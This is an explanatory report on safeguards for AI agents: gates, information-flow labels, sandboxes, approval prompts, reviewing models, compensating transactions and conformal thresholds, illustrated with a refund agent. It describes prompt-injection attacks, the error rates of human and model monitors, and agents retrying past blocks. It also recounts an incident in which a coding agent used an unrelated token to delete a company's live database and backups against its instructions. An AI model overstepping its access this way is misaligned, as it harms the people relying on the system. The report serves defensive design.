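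These results probably overstate how well the method works, since SOPBench supplies precise procedures that are easy to turn into code, and few companies have such rules. Xiao and Liu also work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of the company's software. But the small loss of legitimate work is plausible. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) even found that simple checks in code could raise an agent's success rate by stopping mistaken database changes that would have made the task impossible to finish.

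Xiao and colleagues tested this kind of gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other text that the agent reads. They replayed recorded runs from 22 models and blocked tool calls whose target came from such text and was not part of the task. The share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, and the gate wrongly blocked 0.8% of legitimate work. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others did harm through the text of its reply, like the false promise of $500.

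### Following the data

The shop's most serious risk in a reply is another customer's address. A gate can guard against it without reading the text, by keeping track of what the agent has seen. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, attach a label to the agent's working text. The label has two parts, the set R of people who may read everything in it and a level of trust t. When the agent reads something new with the label (R′, t′), the label becomes

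(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

After the agent reads two pieces of information, only readers allowed to see both may receive what it writes, and the trust level drops to the lower of the two. For example, the agent might read Anna's order, which the shop and Anna may see, and then open Ben's by mistake. Only the shop may see both orders, so the gate blocks a reply to Anna. It blocks the reply even if the draft doesn't mention Ben, because nobody can tell from outside the model which facts influenced the wording.

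Labels of this kind can only become stricter, so reading more data never lifts a block. An agent that has read one untrusted web page may be unable to do anything important for the rest of its run. Complaints are also untrusted text, so a rule that allows refunds based only on trusted data would block every refund.

Kravchenko and colleagues add ways for the agent to continue. An authorised person or program can approve one exact call, or a trusted program can remove the sensitive parts of the data. The agent can also open a temporary branch that reads the complaint and returns only a value in a fixed format, such as "damaged", "undamaged" or "unclear". The main agent never sees the complaint. A manipulated branch can still return "damaged" for an intact kettle, so the shop must decide explicitly whether to trust the answer.

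APPA checks each call before it runs and again when it returns. The first check works out which label the result would produce. If a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step, a gate that checked only the current label would detect the problem only after the email had been sent. The second check examines the actual result before the agent sees it.

In a test with 20 office scenarios and three models, agents with APPA completed 88% to 90% of tasks, and no attacks succeeded in 600 runs. With the policies relaxed, they completed 90.0% to 92.5%, but 30.0% to 39.5% of runs ended in a successful attack. When the researchers removed the suggestions for getting past a block, one model's completion rate fell from 88% to 35%. Without the temporary branches, it fell to 56.5%. Neither removal changed how secure the blocking was, but most of the completed tasks depended on these ways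 to continue after a block.

No attacks succeeded on a second benchmark either, which brings the total to 1,320 protected runs without a successful attack. Even if the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 0.2%, and the runs repeat only 44 task designs. On the second benchmark, agents with APPA completed 64% to 77% of tasks, and a rival policy did better with one model under ordinary prompts.

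### Sandboxes and coding agents

Limits on individual calls work best when each tool does one thing, but a coding agent usually has a shell, which can run almost any command. *Tether* (2026) compares policies that should stop an agent from uploading a copy of a protected file. The rule is exact when the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, but with a shell the gate can check only the text of a command, so the rule can only approximate the same intent.

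Makers of coding agents add sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, whatever it tries to do. Anthropic's documentation from May 2026 describes the one in Claude Code. The operating system lets shell commands, and any programs they start, write only to the project folder and contact only approved internet domains. By default they can read almost everything on the computer, so the network limit matters as much as the file limit. Claude Code's own file-editing tools run outside the sandbox and rely on permission rules instead.

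An agent in a sandbox may still ruin the files in the project folder, where it has permission to write, because the sandbox doesn't check individual actions. Permission rules do, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code, not the model, enforces them, so a prompt can't override them.

In Claude Code's manual mode, a person approves most edits, commands and network requests. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that recent versions start most interactive sessions in "auto mode", where a second model reviews actions before they run. If the review on Anthropic's servers doesn't produce a decision, Claude Code denies the action. Auto mode "does not guarantee safety", according to the documentation. The second model isn't a reference monitor by Anderson's standard, because nobody can verify it completely. The user's "deny" rules come closer to meeting that standard, because they are fixed and apply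 in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all permission prompts.

Mandl and colleagues compared the makers' documentation in October 2026.

| Coding agent | What restricts its reach | What controls its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A sandbox for shell commands | Rules, a person or a second model |
| OpenAI Codex | A sandbox | An approval policy, with approval required for calls marked destructive |
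| Gemini CLI | An optional sandbox | Approval modes, with confirmation of each tool call in untrusted folders |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | A separate branch and a restricted network | Review of the finished proposal |

### The Agent Control Standard

A company that uses several agent products may have to write the same limits several times. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is an attempt to avoid this. Its developers donated it to OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced it in September. The announcement also covered a new list of the ten main risks for language model applications, based partly on thousands of real incidents. "Excessive agency", giving a system more power than its job needs, now ranks third.

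The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms expose "hooks" and how policies work through them. A hook is a fixed point where the platform pauses and requests a verdict from a separate program, the Guardian. A May 2026 draft has 16 hooks. Every implementation must cover the start and end of a session, the incoming message or trigger, each tool call and its result, and the agent's response. The Guardian can allow, deny or modify a step, request approval, or defer the decision.

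The response hook could help with the false promise of $500, because the Guardian can hold back the reply before the customer sees it. The Guardian would still need a way to recognise the promise.

Microsoft's separate *Agent Control Specification*, which has the same initials, returns "deny" whenever the gate itself fails. It keeps no memory between calls, so the shop's software would have to supply the day's refund total each time. Neither document can settle what the shop's daily cap should be. Mandl and colleagues note that OWASP's standard, still a preview version, provides places to intervene but doesn't determine which of them a process needs.

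### Permitted steps that add up to harm

An agent can cause damage without making a forbidden call. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, imagine an agent with permission to restart a service. A false log entry leads it to do so repeatedly. Each restart is allowed, but together they keep the service offline. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, points out that a gate can't detect such patterns if it evaluates each request separately.

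RATION, developed at Perplexity and two universities, tracks running totals of what an agent does. A model extracts firm limits from the user's request, such as "at most three emails", and ordinary code blocks any call that would exceed them. RATION also sets thresholds for tool calls, changes and tokens at the 95th percentile of past runs of similar tasks. When a run passes one of these thresholds, the software holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider.

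About 5% of ordinary runs should exceed each of these three thresholds, and up to 15% should exceed at least one. Blocking all of those runs would disrupt too much ordinary work, so each intervention raises the threshold by half. After five interventions, the threshold is about 7.6 times its original level. A persistent agent can therefore continue, and only the firm limits provide a guarantee like the refund cap's.

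On the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION cut the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% without reducing the number of tasks completed. On the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The 16.5% of attacks that still succeeded suggest that unusual activity is a useful but incomplete warning sign, since some attacks need only a few ordinary-looking calls.

Rules about harmful sequences of actions can check more than totals, but *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that rules based on history depend on reliable information about where data came from. General rules also raise many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded runs in which such rules flagged about 70% of attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. At those rates, if one run in 1,000 were an attack, more than 99% of the flagged runs would be harmless.

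### Wrong policies and limits that people switch off

A gate enforces a mistaken policy as reliably as a good one. If somebody mistypes a $42 refund limit as $4,200, the agent can refund $4,200 and every log entry will show a valid decision. ContrAgent's software can find rules that contradict each other, such as one that requires more than seven calls and another that allows at most five, but it can't detect a wrong number in a single rule. Kravchenko and colleagues warn that mistakes in a tool's description can create false assurance, because APPA relies on those descriptions to label data.

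Language models now help write many policies, which adds another source of error. In RATION, a model extracts the limits from each request, so it could miss one. ContrAgent also uses a model to draft rules, but it translates each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review before use. For the shop, a few permanent limits that an employee has read carefully are safer than a new policy for every complaint.

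Limits that are too tight cause trouble every day, while limits that are too loose usually go unnoticed until something goes wrong. If a gate wrongly blocks 1% of calls, independently of each other, an agent that makes 20 calls will hit at least one wrong block in 18% of its runs. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that some turn on a setting that skips the prompts altogether. A sandbox avoids most interruptions, but it has to be reconfigured for each new capability, and tasks that need access to the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation.

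Before switching a gate on, the shop can check for both kinds of error by applying the new limits to its records of past runs. In a replay of runs from 23 models, ContrAgent's rules wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models, and 4.5% for the worst. A replay can't show what an agent would have done after a block, so the shop should also watch whether the live agent recovers or gives up.

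## Delaying, approving and undoing actions

The shop's gate lets through any refund within its limits, including $40 for a kettle that arrived undamaged. If somebody notices the mistake before the money leaves, the shop loses nothing. Once the money has left, the shop can only ask the customer to pay it back. A process can therefore delay an action, require someone to approve it, or prepare a way to undo it.

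### Drafts, branches and test copies

Staging means preparing an action somewhere it has no effect yet, such as in a draft email, a separate code branch or a test copy of a database. For example, the cloud company Railway lets customers collect changes to their servers, review them and discard any of them before deployment, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

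For the kettle, the agent could add the $40 refund to a list of pending payments instead of having the payment company pay at once. Ordinary code would pay it 24 hours later unless somebody had removed it. This also lowers the bound that the daily cap puts on losses. If stopping the agent also cancels its pending refunds, the bound becomes

L ≤ C × (D − H)

where C is the daily cap and D the number of days to detection, as before, and H is the length of the hold in days. With a cap of $3,000, three days to detection and a one-day hold, the most the shop can lose falls from $9,000 to $6,000. Customers with valid claims wait a day longer, and the reply must not tell them that the shop has already paid.

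A test copy protects the real system only if the copy cannot reach it. For example, if the test version of the refund program holds the real payment password, a test refund pays out real money.

### Transactions and repeated requests

A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. When the shop accepts the kettle refund, its code must mark the kettle as refunded, add $40 to the day's total and store the approval. If the server crashes after the first change, the database discards that change, so the kettle isn't marked as refunded without the $40 being added to the total. Transactions can also hide unfinished changes from other programs, so later steps don't use unaccepted work.

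The payment company's computers are outside the shop's transaction. If the code pays first and crashes before recording the refund, a new run finds no record of the refund and pays again. If it records the refund first and crashes before paying, the customer gets nothing. The usual fix is to record the refund as "pending" in the transaction, request the payment, and then mark the refund as "paid". After a crash, the code resumes every pending refund.

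The code may be retrying a request that already reached the payment company, so it sends an idempotency key, a unique label for that request. If the company has already processed a request with the same key, it returns the earlier result without paying again. The code must create the key once, when it records the pending refund, and use it for every retry. If the agent restarts the job and the code creates a new key, the company will repeat a refund it has already paid.

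The key prevents repeats of one request, but not a second refund made through a different request. If an employee has already refunded the kettle by phone, that refund had a different key, so the agent's request still goes through. The study *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* tested a guard that recognised completed actions only by a marker of this kind. The guard allowed repeats of actions that somebody else had carried out without the marker. The code should therefore also check the order record for any earlier refund.

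### Sagas and compensation

If the shop kept one transaction open from the complaint until the reply, it could lock records that other programs need. An agent may take seconds to minutes between reading data and acting on it, as Khan (2026) notes in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*.

Long database jobs caused the same trouble decades ago. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of short transactions, with other work allowed in between. The system guarantees that either all of them finish or compensating transactions make up for the part that did. If a saga fails after three steps, the system runs

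T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

where each C compensates for the T with the same number. For a kettle that the shop wants back, the saga might look like this:

| Step | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve $40 of the day's refund allowance | Release the $40 | The gate has turned away another customer |
| Book a courier to collect the kettle | Cancel the booking | A cancellation fee |
| Pay the customer $40 | Ask for the money back | The customer refuses |
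| Send the reply | Send a correction | The customer has read the first reply |

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) describes compensation as undoing an action's effects "in a semantic manner" while leaving other people's later work intact. It does not return the database to its earlier state. Suppose the day's refunds total $1,000, and then the $40 kettle refund and another customer's $60 refund bring them to $1,100. Cancelling the kettle refund subtracts $40, leaving $1,060. Restoring the old total of $1,000 would also erase the other customer's refund.

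The order of the steps matters because some compensations undo their step much more completely than others. The shop should reserve the allowance and book the courier before it pays, since it can cancel both if something goes wrong. It should send the reply after the payment, because code can retry a failed email until it goes out.

Some effects have no real compensation. A second email can correct a wrong delivery date, but it cannot undo the disclosure of another customer's address. Khan observes that database recovery assumes a system can reverse its effects, and that this assumption fails for outgoing emails and payments.

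### Matching the control to the action

Mandl and colleagues combine the difficulty of checking a result with the difficulty of reversing it, and recommend a different arrangement for each combination.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A wide variation space, with automatic acceptance | Acceptance, with spot checks or later review |
| Irreversible | A narrow variation space, with a strict check before the effect | Human approval, or no language model during the run |

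A code change on a separate branch, with good tests, belongs in the top left cell. Product descriptions for the shop's website belong in the top right, since staff can read a sample each week and correct the bad ones. The amount of a refund is easy to check, but the payment is hard to reverse, so code should check the amount before every payment. It is hard to check whether the kettle arrived cracked, and a wrong answer leads to a payment that the shop cannot take back.

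Designers can also move an action to a safer cell of the table. The 24-hour hold makes a refund reversible for a day, and a required photograph makes the damage easier to check. Like the rest of Mandl and colleagues' design, the table is untested. It also leaves the hardest decisions to people, and those decisions may be hard for people for the same reasons they are hard for software.

### A deleted database

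Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account two days later.

The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing. As Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent tried to fix mismatched credentials by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also permitted deletions. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the live data and the backups that Railway kept with it, without any prompt for confirmation.

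The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect rental cars, but the businesses had no record of their bookings. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Tom's Hardware reports in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) that Railway eventually recovered the data and that Crane announced the recovery on April 27.

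A delay would have prevented most of the damage. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo deleting a volume through its website, but requests from other software took effect immediately. This was a known gap. Another customer had asked for help with a volume lost on April 13, and in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletions by this route were permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from other software and to backups.

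The process lacked other protections. The staging environment was not really separate, because a token the agent could reach also worked on live data. Crane complains that Railway offered no narrower tokens, while Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, says it did but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious. PocketOS also had no recent backup that it could restore without help. Only the agent's prompt prohibited destructive commands.

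Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. This explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence of the cause because the model generated it afterwards, when asked.

### Human approval and its error rate

A simple approval prompt might not have saved the database. The request identified the volume only by a code beginning "3d2c42fb", and a reviewer who expected work on the test copy could easily have approved it. A better prompt would have named the live database and the service using it. An employee approving a refund likewise needs to see the order record, earlier refunds and the customer's photograph, taken from the shop's records rather than the agent's summary.

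Reviewers often miss even obvious dangers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. To test how carefully people review prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

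The testers rejected only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and fatigue reduced this to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in an artificial environment and may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Still, a reviewer who accepts 86.4% of dangerous commands adds very little protection. Even if this reviewer accepts every harmless command, approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by only 1/0.864, or about 1.16.

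People seem to review requests more carefully when they can judge them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are rarer and easier to understand than shell commands, though some of the rejections probably reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake in the plan. The shop would do better to ask for one approval of a whole refund than for separate approvals of the lookup, the payment and the reply.

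Anthropic also found that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve certain shell commands in advance.

### A model in the reviewer's place

Anthropic addresses this with auto mode, in which a model reviews commands. On the same 1,053 dangerous commands, the model blocked 937, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only six that they blocked.

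If the testers and the model had both reviewed every command, they would have caught 943 of the dangerous ones, or 89.6%, which is little more than the model caught alone. The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only about 5% of the 116 that the model missed, so the commands the model missed were also harder for people to catch.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

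Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a less favourable earlier test, in which the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real work. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In the first of two review stages, a fast filter missed only 6.6% of these actions but flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage re-examined the flagged actions, which cut wrong blocks to 0.4% of ordinary actions but let more dangerous ones through.

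In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history, where a careful colleague would probably have asked first.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. But it often can't determine where a value came from. A reviewer built this way for the shop couldn't determine whether the agent had looked up the order number in a refund request or invented it.

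Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people let it run for longer, so independent tests would be more convincing. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Mandl and colleagues add that using a model as the reviewer makes the acceptance check itself probabilistic, and that nobody has established when such a check can reliably contain another model's variation. A model seems the better reviewer for hundreds of routine commands, but a few irreversible ones are better handled by a fixed limit or delay together with a person who has time to look at the evidence.

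### Approvals that go out of date

An approval can become wrong before the system acts on it. In an example from Khan, one agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds preparing a flight booking. Meanwhile the traveller moves the trip to 21 June, and the agent books the old date even though no part of the system has malfunctioned. The shop has the same problem if an employee approves the kettle refund at 10:00, a colleague pays it by phone at 10:05 and the agent pays it again at 10:10.

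Software can block an action if the record has changed since the check, but some changes don't matter, such as a corrected spelling in the customer's name. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, from September 2026, measured how well different guards distinguish harmless changes from ones that make the action unsafe. It used 16 database operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. Another program made one of the two kinds of change between the check and the write.

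| Guard | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| A separate check just before the write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Block after any change in the system | 0% | 100% |
| Block if the record's version number has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Recheck the conditions as part of the write | 0% | 0% |
| The same, but with permission checked separately | 9.1% | 0% |

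Harmful changes occurred in 45.5% of the trials, and without a guard each one caused an unsafe write. The separate check did no better because the experiment always placed the change between the check and the write. When changes occurred at random times, a separate check allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, because that gap was very short. The gap can last for hours when a person approves an action.

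The version number must come from ordinary software. In a test with three small models, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the guard relied on the number the model wrote in its request, and none did when the software kept the number itself. In 43.7% of its requests, one of the models, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had been given.

Rechecking the conditions gave the best results in the table, but only for conditions that somebody had written down. In a further test of five hazards outside those conditions, including an expired approval, it allowed all five. The version check is cruder, but it stopped three of them because it reacts to any change in the record. It missed the two that involved changes elsewhere in the database.

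The shop should therefore check again, in the transaction that records the kettle's pending refund, that the kettle has not already been refunded, that it was delivered within the last 30 days, and that there is an unexpired approval for exactly $40. The 24-hour hold gives the shop more time to find a mistake, but these facts may change during the hold, so the shop must repeat the checks just before payment.

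The message an agent receives after its action is blocked also affects whether it tries again. In a further test with four small models, where any second attempt would have been unsafe, the models tried again in 48.2% of cases when the message reported only that the version had changed and supplied possibly outdated data, compared with 1.6% when it identified the failed condition and gave the current value.

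### Automatic stops

An agent that keeps trying after a block may eventually get past it. An automatic stop halts the agent after a set number of failures. Claude Code's auto mode stops after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, then returns to manual approval. If nobody is there to approve actions, the program shuts down.

Three blocks in a row suggest that the agent is pushing towards one forbidden result. The limit of 20 blocks in total catches an agent that mixes harmless actions with its attempts, but it can also stop a long session in which the agent has done nothing wrong. If the reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions, a blameless agent would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions on average.

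When a fault affects every run, the shop needs a way to stop all of them. Suppose the acceptance check normally rejects 2% of proposed refunds, and the shop halts all payments if it rejects at least five in a batch of 50. If rejections are independent, about one normal batch in 300 triggers the stop. At 50,000 refund requests a month, or 1,000 batches, that means about three false alarms. If a faulty model update raises the rejection rate to 20%, the first batch after the update has about a 98% chance of triggering the stop.

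This kind of stop reacts only to detected failures. It wouldn't have helped PocketOS, where the first harmful request succeeded. Undeserved refunds that pass every check also don't count towards the limit.

The stop has to work outside the agent, for example by making the gate refuse all new payments. It also has to deal with unfinished sagas. If the shop halts everything after booking the courier but before refunding the customer, the courier collects the kettle and the customer has neither the kettle nor the money. The stop should block new refunds but let ordinary code cancel bookings and complete other compensations. Only an employee should be able to switch payments back on.

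## Deciding when to act, ask or decline

A person with time to examine the evidence is a useful safeguard, but a shop with 50,000 complaints a month cannot have an employee study each one. It needs a rule for which decisions the agent may carry out alone. Usually, software estimates how likely each output is to be wrong, and the system acts only if the estimate is below a stated limit, called a tolerance threshold.

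An agent that doesn't act can abstain because evidence is missing, escalate a risky decision to a responsible person, or ask the customer to clarify an ambiguous request. If a customer with three items on order writes only "it arrived in pieces", for example, the agent should ask which item they mean. Song recommends recording these outcomes separately. A single count of unresolved complaints wouldn't show whether the shop needs better records, more staff or a clearer complaint form.

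### The cost rule

Let q be the probability that a proposed decision is wrong, E the cost of a wrong decision and V the cost of a review. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is q × E. If an employee reviews the decision and always gets it right, the cost is V. The agent should therefore act alone when

q × E < V, or q < V / E

Suppose a wrong refund for an espresso machine costs the shop $200 and a review costs $4. A review is then worthwhile when the chance that the refund is wrong exceeds 4/200, or 2%. For a $40 kettle the limit is 10%, so the shop shouldn't use one limit for everything it sells. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, traces rules of this kind to C. K. Chow's work in 1970.

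Real reviewers miss some errors. If a reviewer catches a share d of the wrong decisions, a review still leaves an expected loss of q × (1 − d) × E. The agent should then act alone when

q < V / (d × E)

With a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, the limit for the espresso machine rises from 2% to 2.5%. If the reviewer also turns down 5% of valid refunds, at a cost of $30 each, the limit rises to about 3.4%. With a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment, it would be almost 15%. The limit is that high because the review is worth so little, not because the agent is safer, so the shop should improve the review before relying on it.

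Asking the customer can cost less than either acting or reviewing. Suppose q is 6% for the espresso machine. Acting alone then has an expected cost of $12, while a perfect review costs $4. Asking for a photograph costs $1 in handling and delay. In 90% of cases the photograph reduces the risk of error to 1%, and the agent pays. The other 10% go to the reviewer. The expected cost is 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 200 + 0.1 × 4, or $3.20.

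### Calibration and ranking

The cost rule needs a value of q for each decision, precise enough to distinguish 1% from 3%. An estimate is calibrated if it matches what happens: among all the decisions with an estimated 98% chance of being right, 98% are right. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, sorts outputs into bins by their estimates and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

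Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, N is the total, acc_b is the share that are right and conf_b is the average estimate.

A calibrated estimate can still be useless. If the agent is right about 90% of complaints, a program that prints "90%" for every one is perfectly calibrated but can't help the shop tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. To test the ranking, AUROC gives the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that a score can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both.

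Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra ranked open conjectures in geometry well by its chance of resolving them, but its estimates were badly calibrated. The model picked conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that proved suitable for the test, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC of its estimates was 0.714, where 0.5 is chance. Nine successes is a small sample, but the results suggest that a mathematician could use the ratings to decide which conjectures to try first, without believing the percentages.

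### Where the estimates come from

Token probabilities are the source that needs the least extra computation, because the network produces them anyway, though many commercial services don't reveal them. Software can combine the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer into one score. This score measures how expected the wording was, not whether the answer is right, and it depends heavily on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) scored the same answers from five small open models in different contexts. The average AUROC was 0.568 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.757 when they followed the prompt that had produced them. The models' stated confidence scored 0.702, so whether it beat token probabilities depended on the context in which those were measured.

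Training a model to follow instructions can make its probabilities unreliable. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that many models trained this way put nearly all the probability on one option of a multiple-choice question, whether or not that option was right.

Any model can state its confidence if the prompt asks for it. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five models scored worse than the guessing strategy.

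Some newer models remain badly overconfident. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models financial questions to answer from a folder of documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% and was right 82.9% of the time. When Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence, it averaged 94.5% and was right 94.8% of the time. Adding irrelevant documents opened a gap of almost five points between Fable 5's confidence and its accuracy as well. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because they were in an unexpected form, so both models were probably somewhat more accurate than these figures suggest. In a test of logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for the three best models.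 For most models, the gap between confidence and accuracy was largest when they were most confident, which is the range that matters for a 2% limit.

Agreement among repeated samples takes more computation but often works better. The score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Kotte compared scores on open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. These are the average AUROCs for some of the tasks:

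| Task | Token probabilities | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Finding names in news articles | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Extracting data into JSON | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Müller and colleagues tested four methods on 685,000 long answers from up to 20 open-weight models, and only agreement on the final answer was well calibrated. But Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that high agreement can be badly misleading. When gpt-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each, at least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.

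Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Müller and colleagues had models reason at length and judge each option separately, whereas Ding had gpt-4.1 pick one of four options without a prompt to reason step by step. When Ding added such a prompt for a smaller model, the error rate among high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%. This may not always help, since the theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that written reasoning can break calibration.

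Developers can also train a separate scorer on graded outputs. Kotte fitted a simple statistical model that combined several of the scores above, but it raised AUROC by only 0.004 on average and lowered it by 0.154 in the worst case. Training the answering model itself may do more. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that extra training raised the AUROC of one confidence score from 0.836 to 0.877 on familiar kinds of question and improved the Brier score on unfamiliar ones.

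The shop shouldn't treat any of these scores as the probability in the cost rule. It would do better to rank complaints by agreement among samples and use its own graded cases to measure how often the agent is wrong at each level of agreement.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control turns such a ranking into a threshold with a guarantee. The score does not need to be calibrated, but a poor score makes the system decline more often.

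An employee first grades n past decisions that played no part in building the agent or the score. For any threshold λ, each case has a loss of 1 if the system would have acted and been wrong, and 0 if it would have been right or declined. R(λ) is the average loss over all n cases. The shop picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

(n × R(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target, such as 5%. The agent then acts on a new complaint only if its score is at least λ. With 99 graded complaints, the figures might be:

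| Threshold | Agent acts | Wrong when acting | Corrected average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 64 | 2 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 75 | 4 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 86 | 7 | 8% |
| None | 99 | 14 | 15% |

For a target of 5%, the shop picks 0.7. The agent acts on 75 of these complaints and declines 24.

The probability that the agent acts on a new case and is wrong is guaranteed to be at most α. If the shop already knew the new case's outcome, it could choose the lowest threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 cases within α. The new case's expected loss would then also be at most α, provided it was equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. The shop doesn't know the outcome, so the formula adds 1, as if the new case were certain to be an error. This can only raise the threshold, and a higher threshold can't increase the loss.

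The argument assumes that the graded and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that the guarantee is an average over possible sets of graded cases, so an unlucky set can yield a threshold that lets through more than 5%.

Declined cases count as zero loss, so the target is easier to meet than it may sound. In the table, 4 of the 75 decisions the agent makes alone are wrong, or 5.3%. A system that acted on only 10% of cases and got half of those wrong would also meet a 5% target. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes methods that limit the error rate among accepted answers instead.

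Some declining is unavoidable with such a limit. If the agent is wrong in a share μ of all cases, the system must decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them, because even a perfect score can't remove more errors than the number of cases it declines. Kotte gives the example of a model with a 24% error rate and a 10% target, which must decline at least 15.6% of cases. Weak scores push the figure higher.

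The method also controls the average error rate, while the cost rule applies to each decision. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 adds 11 complaints, two of them wrong. The total still meets the 5% target, but the error rate among the added complaints is about 18%, far above the 2% limit for an espresso machine.

### A test on database queries

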